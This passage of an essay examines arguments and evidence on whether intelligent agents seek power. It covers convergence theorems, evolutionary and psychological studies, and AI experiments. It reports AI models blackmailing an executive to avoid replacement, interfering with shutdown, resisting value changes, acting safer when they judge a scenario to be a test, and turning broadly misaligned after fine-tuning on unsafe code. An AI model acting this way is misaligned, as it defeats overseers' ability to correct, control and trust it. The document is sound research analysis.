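- Absolute convergence: it chooses the more powerful option with probability 1.

Each claim must hold for every way of assigning probabilities to the agent's goals that fits the three assumptions. Tarsney then considers four definitions of power.

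| Definition | Option A gives more power than option B if | Strongest convergence it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others besides | Strict |
| Interiority | For every lottery B offers, A also offers all those slightly different from it | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

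Inclusion makes A more attractive because an agent can ignore any extra lotteries it doesn't want. An agent that has no use for them need not choose A, however. Interiority is a stronger condition because, for any lottery B offers, A offers a slightly better one that moves a little probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more. Every agent that is not completely indifferent between outcomes will therefore prefer A and accept at least a tiny risk to get it.

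Relabelling allows comparisons between options that lead to different outcomes, as in the opening example, but it can give a misleading impression of power. Suppose the first option gives a 1/2 chance of a holiday, a 1/3 chance of a car and a 1/6 chance of nothing. The second option lets the agent choose between two lotteries. One lottery gives a 1/3 chance of the holiday and a 1/2 chance of the car, the other gives a 1/6 chance of the holiday and a 2/3 chance of the car, and both give a 1/6 chance of nothing.

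If we swap the labels "holiday" and "car", the second option includes the first, so it gives more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent will take the first option if it prefers the holiday and the second if it prefers the car. Tarsney's assumptions make these preferences equally likely, so the extra choice does not make the agent more likely to take the second option.

Tarsney uses the first two definitions to support some of the means that Gallow does not find favoured in general. A dead agent has only one lottery available, which a living agent could perhaps match by doing nothing. Free information never takes a lottery away, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power may help with almost any goal. Tarsney admits that these arguments idealise. The idealisation matters in the argument about survival, because a living agent that does nothing is still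 alive. If it cares about being dead, it can match the dead agent's lottery only if it can also switch itself off later.

### Agents that are easy or hard to please

Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so inclusion and interiority will rarely rank the options. The two definitions that relabel outcomes can rank more pairs of options but still leave many unranked. Tarsney proves that no other definition can rank all the remaining pairs.

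His proof compares two kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first kind lets the agent rule out any one of them and get one of the remaining nine at random. The second kind lets it favour any one outcome, which then has a probability of 3/12, while each of the others has 1/12.

| Agent's goals | Expected value of ruling one out | Expected value of favouring one |
|---|---|---|
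| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 11/12, or about 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, nine are worth 0 | 1/9, or about 0.11 | 3/12, or 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent chooses the first option because it wants protection from the one outcome it dislikes. The hard-to-please agent chooses the second because it wants a better chance of the one outcome it likes. We can know nothing about which outcomes an agent prefers and still be almost certain that it is easy to please, or almost certain that it is hard to please. A general ranking will give the wrong prediction in one of these cases, whichever option it puts higher. A ranking that puts the options level will also be wrong, because neither kind of agent is indifferent between them.

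Turner and colleagues' measure does rank the two options, but the ranking depends on assumptions about how goals vary. If the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, the first option scores about 0.55 and the second about 0.57. If nearly all agents are easy to please, the order reverses. Predicting how an AI will choose between such options therefore requires knowing something about where its goals came from.

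Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more about agents that could gain near-absolute power. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected value can do better than this, since it can choose its favourite outcome. In the example with ten outcomes, both agents would then get an expected value of 1. No agent could have perfect control in practice, but near-perfect control would be nearly as good.

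The two agents still differ in how much they would risk for absolute power. The easy-to-please agent can already get 1 by ruling out the outcome it dislikes, so it has nothing to gain. The hard-to-please agent can get only 0.25 without absolute power, so if a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 25%. Tarsney therefore expects most agents to find near-absolute power tempting unless they can expect to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by trying to get it.

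He thinks his results may predict little in a world where many powerful agents restrain each other, as people do now. Seeking power in such a world is often risky and can mean giving up other things, such as a quiet private life.

### Whether keeping options open threatens anyone

Thorstad's main objection to Turner and colleagues' theorem is that an agent can seek power in their sense without taking any from people. He thinks the objection also applies to many of the results that build on theirs. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent could want more of it in order to save whales. Most people would welcome some kinds of power-seeking in this sense. For example, Turner and colleagues themselves suggest that a robot in a room with a vase would tend not to break it immediately, because it would lose options by doing so.

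Thorstad accepts that resisting shutdown is important to the argument that AI could take over. But he says it mainly answers a later question, whether people could simply switch off an AI that was already trying to disempower them. Resisting shutdown doesn't show that an AI would try to disempower people. A robot gardener might hide its off switch so that it could keep watering the roses, without wanting any power over people.

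However, if people permanently lost the ability to switch off a very capable AI, they would already have lost some control. The theorem is therefore relevant to whether humans could correct a superintelligence, even though it does not show that a superintelligence would want to rule them.

Tarsney does not prove that gaining power requires taking it from others, and he says that power as he defines it is not always competitive. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings and the others would agree, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But he thinks it plausible that when people want different things and will not defer to each other, one person's power must at least partly limit another's. If an AI had near-absolute power over matters that people cared about, those people could get their way only if the AI let them.

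Another of Thorstad's objections concerns how we count outcomes. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of states called Dreamland, which an AI can enter but never leave. Inside, it can move freely between states where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the AI could do outside, so by the theorem's reasoning, most reward functions favour going in.

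If we accept this result, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. If we reject it because an intelligent agent would regard all of Dreamland as much the same, we can no longer argue that it would avoid shutdown just because shutdown is a single state. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer. The calculation that favours 99 outcomes over one has the same problem, because we could also divide being switched off into 99 outcomes, one for each position of the robot's arm.

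Tarsney's two definitions that relabel outcomes face this problem too, because they treat a set of harmless states as equivalent to a set of important ones. Inclusion and interiority avoid it because they compare the same outcomes under each option, and Dreamland does not offer what the AI could do outside it. Their weakness is that a real agent may, as Gallow argues, also care about how it gets an outcome. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi, for example, may not want to interrupt its work to seize more computers, even if doing so would eventually let it calculate more digits. To account for this, we could describe outcomes in enough detail to include the agent's present choice, but then two options never lead to the same outcome, so neither can include the other.

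Thorstad's last objection is to reshuffling values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of reshuffles that favour a crime, without making him much more likely to commit one. He thinks the same could be true of an AI with a reasonable but imperfect ability to learn values.

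This is a good objection to using the theorems as forecasts, and Tarsney largely accepts it. He does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, and he says those goals might predictably lead the systems to avoid seeking power.

The objection applies only partly to his result about interiority, because that result does not depend on reshuffling. If one option allowed an AI to do slightly better whatever it wanted, every AI that cared only about final outcomes would choose it, including one with excellent values. An AI that objected to taking power as such might still refuse. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an AI's basic preferences, we should think it just as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. But developers can try to train AI systems to let people switch them off. If this works nine times in ten, we can infer very little about what a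 system will do from the number of outcomes it could reach by staying on.

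## What evolution and human behaviour show about intelligence and dominance

We learn little about an agent by counting possible goals if we know where its goals came from. Human goals came from evolution, and humans are the only species whose general intelligence has given it power over nearly all the others. Some people take this power as evidence that superior intelligence leads to dominance. Others reply that our urge to dominate comes from evolution rather than intelligence, or doubt that intelligence has been such a success.

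### Horseshoe crabs and human beings

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, David Klotz argues that people who want to build artificial general intelligence take its value for granted. He tests this assumption by asking whether general intelligence has survival value, which he separates from usefulness and moral worth. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion, both without anything like general intelligence.

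Mass extinctions don't seem to have favoured clever animals either. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about three quarters of all species died out. According to the studies Klotz cites, being small, eating many kinds of food, and burrowing or living partly in water helped animals survive. Mammals evolved larger brains only afterwards, as they took over the places the dinosaurs had left.

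A trait can also help individuals while endangering their species. Birds with relatively large brains have lower mortality rates, but larger-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters. Software that can copy itself in minutes would not have this drawback. Many mammals are also endangered because humans hunt them or take their land, so large brains may be a disadvantage mainly in a world with humans.

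Klotz thinks general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the species using it with extinction. Humans took about 290,000 years to invent farming and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. He argues that the ability to change the world exceeds the ability to predict the results, so even an AI that shared our values could create such dangers. Intelligence is probably not the only survival strategy that can threaten its users, though. Cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to many other microbes and may have helped to cause an ice age that threatened the cyanobacteria too. Unlike humans, who built nuclear weapons on purpose, cyanobacteria couldn't have known what they were doing.

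The comparison with horseshoe crabs is also uneven, because it sets 450 million years for a whole group of related animals against 300,000 years for one species, ours. Vertebrates, the group that includes us, are older than horseshoe crabs. A young species can't have a long record yet, just as a healthy woman of 20 can't have shown that she will live to 90.

Klotz concedes that the human record is too short to prove that intelligence is harmful, and that we notice surviving simple organisms more than extinct ones. He also accepts that people can pass on knowledge about dangers much faster than genes can change, and that AI may differ from living things in ways that matter. The objection he finds most compelling is that an intelligent species might deflect an asteroid, which no horseshoe crab could do. He answers that we seem to create new dangers faster than we learn to control them. His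 evidence is therefore a better reason for caution than for concluding that intelligence is harmful.

Survival time is a poor measure of worth. Suppose one planet has only bacteria for three billion years, while another has people for a million years before they die out. Most of us would find more to value on the second, including friendship and music, although it would also contain more suffering. Klotz accepts that understanding and beauty may matter however long a species lasts.

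How long a species survives is also weak evidence of its dominance. Horseshoe crabs have survived for 450 million years, yet companies catch them and drain some of their blood to test medicines for contamination. Humans can do this to them even though our own species may last only a little longer. Similarly, a superintelligence that would eventually destroy itself could still take control of humans first.

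### Intelligence that came with values

Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". A berry's bitter taste both signals that it may be poisonous and makes an animal dislike it and spit it out. Eyes likewise pick out dangers and opportunities instead of recording everything equally. Knowing and valuing developed together in animals because both helped them survive.

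He thinks any intelligence that kept the two apart would be unable to act, because it would have too much to consider. In chess, a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn. Over 60 turns, this gives

$$30^{60} \approx 4 \times 10^{88}$$

possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world allows far more possibilities than chess does. This is his version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what is relevant without examining everything. Animals manage because their values direct their attention. Heylighen concludes that a machine obsessed with paperclips could never be flexible enough to take over the world.

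However, chess programs easily beat the best human players without examining all those sequences, and their only goal is to win. AlphaZero, a program made by Google DeepMind, learned which moves deserved attention by playing against itself. So an intelligent system needs a way to recognise what is relevant, but this need not come from evolution or include any concern for others. Heylighen could reply that chess has fixed rules, and that rules of thumb for one game are useless in many others. A machine that could cope with the whole world might need many guides to relevance, but these could all serve one goal, as a detective can learn to notice mud, train tickets and nervous laughter because they help her solve crimes.

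He also argues that a machine could never eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips, because nobody could list them all, from termites to sunspots. This is true, but the machine might not need to eliminate them all. People wiped out the wolves in Britain without first listing everything else that could harm sheep.

Heylighen makes a better case when he argues, as LeCun and Zador do, that AI need not have inherited our desire to dominate. Animals whose ancestors competed for food and mates tend to compete too, and those that live in groups often form pecking orders. He thinks humans pursue wealth and status for the same reason. But AI systems survive in the market if people find them useful, so he expects them to be submissive. He worries more that they will flatter users who have delusions.

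But selection for usefulness does not always produce gentleness. Breeders made guard dogs aggressive because aggression was useful. Heylighen also says that an AI does nothing to restore its own electricity when the supply fails. That is true of an ordinary chatbot, but a program that kept a hospital's computers running would have to deal with power cuts to do its job, much as Russell's robot has to stay on to fetch coffee.

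As he points out, most of the texts that language models learn human values from condemn murder and theft. But the texts also include biographies of conquerors and advice on winning elections. If models can learn our kindness without having evolved, they might learn our ambition the same way. His account therefore gives us reason to expect that AI will have some human values, but not that it will have only the good ones.

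### The comparison with gorillas

Gorillas are much stronger than humans, but their future now depends mainly on what humans do. Bostrom used this comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014) to suggest that our future could depend on a superintelligence in the same way. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell used the name "the gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans could keep control of machines much more intelligent than themselves.

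Hardly anyone hates gorillas, yet people clear the forests gorillas live in for farms and mines, and hunters kill them for meat. This is good evidence that one species can threaten another without malice, and without deciding that intelligence is the highest value. It also shows that a species at the mercy of a more intelligent one need not go extinct. There were once only a few hundred mountain gorillas, but rangers and vets have helped to bring their numbers above 1,000. But the gorillas could do nothing if people stopped protecting them.

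Humans came to dominate through large groups, language, and tools that people improved over many generations, so the comparison does not show that individual intelligence was enough to give us this power. An unarmed person alone in the forest, however intelligent, would have little chance against an angry gorilla. Our intelligence also hasn't given us control over every other species. We have been trying to get rid of rats and mosquitoes for centuries, but they breed quickly and can live almost anywhere. Humans also live almost everywhere, but we breed slowly, as gorillas do, and most of us depend on farms and power stations that an enemy could seize.

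Gorillas also had no part in making us. They couldn't choose our goals, test us before we entered their habitat, or agree not to create us. People can do all these things with AI, at least for now. So the comparison is a good reason to think that losing control to a superior intelligence would be serious, but we can't use it to estimate how likely that is.

### Cleverness and callousness

If intelligence itself led to a desire for control, we might expect more intelligent people to be more manipulative. Psychologists have studied this using the "dark triad" of personality traits: Machiavellianism, a cold, calculating readiness to manipulate people; narcissism, an inflated sense of self-importance; and psychopathy, which combines callousness with impulsive behaviour.

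O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, combined results from 48 samples totalling 10,313 participants. They tested an "evil genius" hypothesis, that intelligent people are more exploitative, against a "compensatory" hypothesis, that less intelligent people manipulate others to make up for what they lack. The results gave little support to either. The average correlations between intelligence and the three Dark Triad traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) ranged from 0.03 to −0.05, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. A correlation of −0.05 accounts for only a quarter of one per cent of the differences between people in a trait.

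*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a later meta-analysis of 143 studies, found much the same. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, another meta-analysis, is instead about cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what other people think and feel.

| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | People in those studies | Correlation with cognitive empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | −0.075 | 34,253 | −0.229 |
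| Machiavellianism | 0.024 | 1,901 | −0.089 |
| Narcissism | 0.025 | 2,634 | 0.061 |

The figures for narcissism, and the one for Machiavellianism and intelligence, are small enough that they could be due to chance. The small negative link between psychopathy and intelligence comes from the impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy. Superficial charm and a tendency to manipulate people had no link with intelligence.

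These averages may hide some larger effects. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* pooled the raw data on 966 people from seven of the studies and found a correlation of −0.32 between psychopathy and intelligence. But this was a small part of the evidence, and pooling groups with different average scores can produce a much stronger correlation than exists within each group. *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* cites more recent research that did find a link between Machiavellianism and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. O'Boyle and colleagues point out that most studies ask people to describe themselves, and a skilled manipulator may not answer honestly.

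Still, the evidence counts against the idea that greater intelligence generally makes people either ruthless or kind. Intelligence and callousness seem to vary almost independently, at least within the human range. If they are fully independent, one person in a hundred will be in both the most intelligent tenth of the population and the most callous tenth. A weak average relationship is therefore little comfort if a single callous superintelligence could do enormous harm.

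### When cleverer players cooperate

Intelligence could make people easier to live with, even if it doesn't make them kinder, by helping them see that they benefit from cooperating. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested this with simple games. They measured participants' intelligence, then on another day had the higher and lower scorers play in separate groups.

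One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, they earn 48 points each, and if both defect, 25 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the other player earns 12. A player who defects against a cooperative partner therefore gains 2 points immediately. But if the partner responds by always defecting, the player earns at least 23 points less in every later round than if both had cooperated.

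The players did not know when a game would end, because chance decided after each round whether there would be another. If p is the chance of another round, and a partner would never forgive a defection, it pays to keep cooperating when

$$\frac{48}{1-p} > 50 + \frac{25p}{1-p}$$

which means that p must be greater than 0.08. So even a completely selfish player should cooperate with such a partner if there is more than an 8% chance of another round.

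Proto and colleagues found that higher intelligence had a large, lasting and positive effect on cooperation, especially in games like this one, where a small immediate gain can lead to larger losses later. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism, also affected cooperation, but only temporarily. One explanation is that less intelligent players more often failed to follow a strategy they understood. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people with lower intelligence scores were more likely to ignore a signal to switch from reading letters on the right of a screen to those on the left, even if they could state the rule correctly.

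This is encouraging evidence about how intelligence affects behaviour when partners will meet again and can punish each other. But it does not show that intelligent players care more about their partners. In the example, cooperation benefits a player only because the other player can retaliate, and people might be unable to retaliate against a superintelligence.

In the repeated games studied in *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022), groups that mixed people of different intelligence cooperated more overall than groups separated by intelligence. The less intelligent players did better in mixed groups, but the more intelligent ones did worse, so they would have had a selfish reason to avoid the others if they could.

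Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players put less trust in partners who scored lower. They also studied the battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, like a couple who want to go out together but disagree about where. When the difference between the prizes was small, more intelligent players who knew their partner's score tried to force the outcome they preferred. Even among humans, then, greater intelligence led to more cooperation in some conditions and to attempts at domination in others.

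### Power in society

In human societies, the most powerful people are rarely the ones who are best at solving abstract problems. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and Leadership*, combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership, after correcting for the limited range of people in some studies. If both follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two people picked at random has about a 59% chance of being the better leader by these measures, a real but small advantage over the 50% expected by chance.

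Power depends more on authority and trust than on intelligence. A president can move an army with a phone call because millions of people accept that the office carries the right to give orders. If a much cleverer stranger made the same call, nobody would obey. Even brilliant inventors can remain powerless. Richard Trevithick, who built the first steam locomotive to run on rails, died poor in 1833, while Britain, which had many engineers like him, was building an empire.

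Being much better than people at science and engineering would not automatically give an AI political power. Stalin achieved many of his goals because others obeyed him, and he would probably have achieved far less without the Communist Party and the secret police. His success therefore doesn't make him one of the most intelligent people who ever lived, even if intelligence is defined as the ability to achieve goals, because the definition requires that ability to work across many kinds of situation.

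This is a good argument against imagining one brilliant machine that outwits the world from a single computer. But intelligence can still be important even if ambition, charm and luck keep the most intelligent person from becoming president. And if groups achieve what individuals can't, AI may have an advantage. A human leader has to recruit followers one by one and can never be sure of their loyalty, while people can copy an AI thousands of times, and the copies could share what they learned far more quickly than people can.

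Copies of the same agent might not cooperate. A thousand copies of Stalin would probably fight over who was in charge, because each would want power for himself. Copies of a paperclip maximiser would have less to fight about, because their goal would be met whichever of them made the paperclips. But the maximisers would still need electricity and machines, which people now control, so they might have to earn people's trust or seize what they needed.

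### Motives that humans share

The people in these experiments and the rulers in history all had motives that evolved in the same species. Most people love someone, and even callous people usually want food, comfort and company, and need other people to get them. People also grow old and can't be copied. So when we compare more and less intelligent humans, we are comparing minds that want many of the same things.

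Studies of humans can show how intelligence affects the pursuit of human goals. Because the people studied have broadly similar goals, the results are much less informative about a mind that wanted only paperclips. The studies also cover a narrow range of ability, which does not extend to superintelligence.

Evolution's influence on human motives limits what both optimists and pessimists can infer from human history. If we set aside Napoleon because his love of conquest came from evolution rather than intelligence, we must also set aside the brilliant doctors who devoted their lives to the poor, because evolution shaped their compassion too.

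## What experiments and incidents with AI systems show

Researchers can try to change a language model's motives without changing its intelligence, which psychologists can't do with people. They can retrain one copy of the model, leave another as it was, and ask both the same questions. They can also compare the preferences of more and less capable models, and observe what models do when a task is very hard.

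### A model that learned to write unsafe code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on new examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a programming request with an answer whose code had a security flaw that the answer never mentioned. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

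Most of the model's answers were still harmless. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how the model usually behaved, because nobody had chosen those 48 questions for their answers.

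Betley and colleagues also trained some copies of the model on safe code, and others on unsafe code that the user had requested for a computer security class. Neither group became harmful, so flaws in the code alone did not change the model. It seems to have mattered that the code would harm a person who had trusted the assistant.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model can become broadly misaligned without being trained on bad code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each set of bad advice had this effect, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. When asked for ten quick ways to raise money, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

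Wang and colleagues got the same effect by rewarding another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so the model had no malicious answers to copy. They suggest that the original model already contained something like a bad character, which a small amount of training could bring out.

### Whether ability stays the same

A model might give harmful answers because retraining had damaged it, rather than because its values had changed. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested this in four models, two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. They trained one copy of each model on safe code and another on unsafe code. GPT-4o then scored the copies' answers to eight open-ended questions on a scale from 0 (least aligned) to 100 (most aligned).

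| Model | Before retraining | After safe code | After unsafe code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Costa and Vicente also gave the four models 228 questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. None showed a detectable loss of knowledge after learning to write unsafe code. The largest drops were about 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A test of this size could miss a small loss, but GPT-4.1's alignment score fell by more than half.

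However, retraining did change how extreme and how consistent the models' answers were. Costa and Vicente asked the models to fill in a questionnaire about morality while playing each of 100 characters. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings for 19% of its answers before retraining, 48% after retraining on safe code, and 73% after retraining on unsafe code. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same character. So retraining did not just replace one set of values with another.

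In a broader test, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) retrained eight models on 13 sets of harmful examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training. On average, six of the models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original scores for knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and showed the largest rise in bad behaviour, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes.

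All eight models gave fewer coherent answers after retraining, although the drop was negligible in one. In Qwen3-8B, the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points. Domingues and colleagues scored behaviour only in coherent answers, so their results for that model exclude many of its responses.

The two newest models changed least. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result, Gemma-4-31B averaged 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.001. Developers may have learned to make values more robust, but two models are too few to show it. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their retraining method hardly reached the parts of Qwen3.8-27B that mattered, because the model has an unusual design. Gemma-4-31B became considerably more deceptive despite its low average.

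### How common and how lasting the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result in GPT-4o but found it much less often in other models. They trained 12 open models on unsafe code, twice each, and only two became misaligned both times. Both were among the largest, and across the whole study larger models tended to be more susceptible.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. This does not necessarily contradict Schreiber and Goldstein's result, because Domingues and colleagues tested no model with more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while both of Schreiber and Goldstein's consistent cases had more than 200 billion. The choice of questions can also affect the results. After training on unsafe code, Domingues and colleagues' models gave almost no misaligned answers, on average, to Betley's eight questions, but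 the wider test showed they had become more discriminatory.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training. Models usually learned to write unsafe code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. This is further evidence that models with nearly the same ability can have different values.

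The effect also seems easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned model on about 200 harmless examples, and its misaligned answers disappeared. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that such repairs can be incomplete. Models retrained on 10,000 examples of good behaviour gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. In one test, misaligned answers were ten times as common when an instruction about coding came before the questions, although the rate was still only 0.41%.

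*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good training answers seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. After removing that difference, the researchers could misalign and realign the model repeatedly.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o with a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that respond to different kinds of text. They found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening this feature made the ordinary model give harmful answers, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

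In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four other models and searched a million web documents for the origins of those features. The documents that matched best included stories about villains and domination. On this account, a model learns from human writing what a bad character is like, and training on bad advice makes it act like one.

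Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that retraining makes a model switch to an evil persona. Before retraining a model, they compared its internal activity when reading each test question with its activity when reading the training examples. The closer a question was to the examples, the more harmful the model's answers were after retraining, and the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. They reject the persona explanation because models that they simply told to act as an evil character showed no such pattern.

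They also rewrote the training examples without changing their content, for example by turning medical advice into computer code. This reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. If training had made the model villainous in general, format should not have mattered so much. But the accounts explain partly different things, since distance predicts which questions will get harmful answers, while stories about villains could explain what those answers are like.

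These experiments support the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible, since models with nearly the same knowledge gave both kind and cruel answers. They also count against the view that understanding human morality is enough to make a system follow it. But none of them produced a paperclip maximiser. The misaligned models gave answers that a human villain might give, and researchers mostly tested what the models said rather than what goals they pursued. Training a model in one bad habit also changed many of its other habits, so its values are not separate parts that engineers can replace one at a time.

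### Whether capable models come to want the same things

If intelligence led towards one set of values, models should agree more as they become more capable. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report this pattern in *Utility Engineering*. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They asked each question several times, and in both orders in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

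They then gave each outcome an average utility and a variance, which measures how much the model's valuation fluctuates. Take two outcomes, x and y. If d is the average utility of x minus that of y, and s² is the sum of their variances, the chance that the model prefers x is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)$$

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. For example, if x averages 1, y averages 0, and each has a variance of 1/2, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If one set of utilities predicts most of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent.

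Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher MMLU scores had more coherent preferences. These models were less likely to prefer outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, such cycles appeared in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. The largest models also named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time when they answered in their own words.

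The utilities of different models also grew more alike with capability. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train large models on much of the same text. Models trained on the same text may share its errors, and the most capable ones may reproduce it most faithfully. Comparing capable models trained on very different texts would better test whether capability itself makes utilities converge.

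Some of the values that appeared were also strange. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. We would not expect such results if greater capability were leading models towards moral truth.

The figure of ten lives is less reliable than it sounds. Mazeika and colleagues calculated it by comparing curves fitted for each country, in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, rather than by asking GPT-4o how many Americans it would sacrifice. Because of the logarithm, small errors in the curves can change the figure a lot. If the two curves had the same slope and the gap between them were half as large, the figure would be about three.

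Critics doubt that such preferences belong to the model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's preferences between countries changed with the setting in which people used it. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, always chose the first option, while GPT-4o showed little or no such bias. When Gemini 3.1 Pro played a student, its choices depended only on price, and it preferred the more expensive option.

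Asking each question in both orders prevents this bias from favouring one outcome, but a model that always chose the first option would then choose each outcome half the time and seem indifferent between them. Part of the rise in coherence may therefore come from larger models reading the question properly, rather than from any values they have acquired. The criticism doesn't account for the agreement between capable models, but it makes it risky to predict what a model would do in one setting from its answers in another.

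Mazeika and colleagues showed that people can deliberately change a model's preferences. They retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias fell, even in situations that the training had not covered. Like the experiments with unsafe code, this suggests that a model's values depend heavily on its training. None of Mazeika and colleagues' case studies tested whether models value intelligence for its own sake.

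### Power on paper and in invented companies

Mazeika and colleagues also scored their outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. Models moderately favoured non-coercive power, and this did not change with capability. More capable models were generally more opposed to coercive power, although a few still favoured it. This is mildly reassuring, but a model that states a preference against coercion may still use it under pressure.

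More capable models were also less willing to have their values changed in future. An agent would have this preference if it wanted to protect its goals, as Bostrom predicted. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this finding does not show models actively resisting changes.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. The new system would not share the goal the researchers had given the model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the blackmail stopped.

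These rates are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone at a real company. The researchers planted the secret, gave the model a motive and left it few other ways to act. They also said they knew of no such case in actual use. The models may have treated the situation as a story in which blackmail was what obviously came next.

In one version of a blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 was asked to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed an executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that the situation was a test. This is evidence against the idea that the model blackmailed people only because it recognised the scenario as fictional. It also suggests that a model can look safer than it is in tests that it recognises.

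Another 2025 experiment tested more directly whether models would resist being shut down. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind later repeated the test with instructions that shutting down mattered more than finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared. This suggests that o3 was probably pursuing the task, or had misunderstood which instruction took priority, rather than acting on a strong drive to survive.

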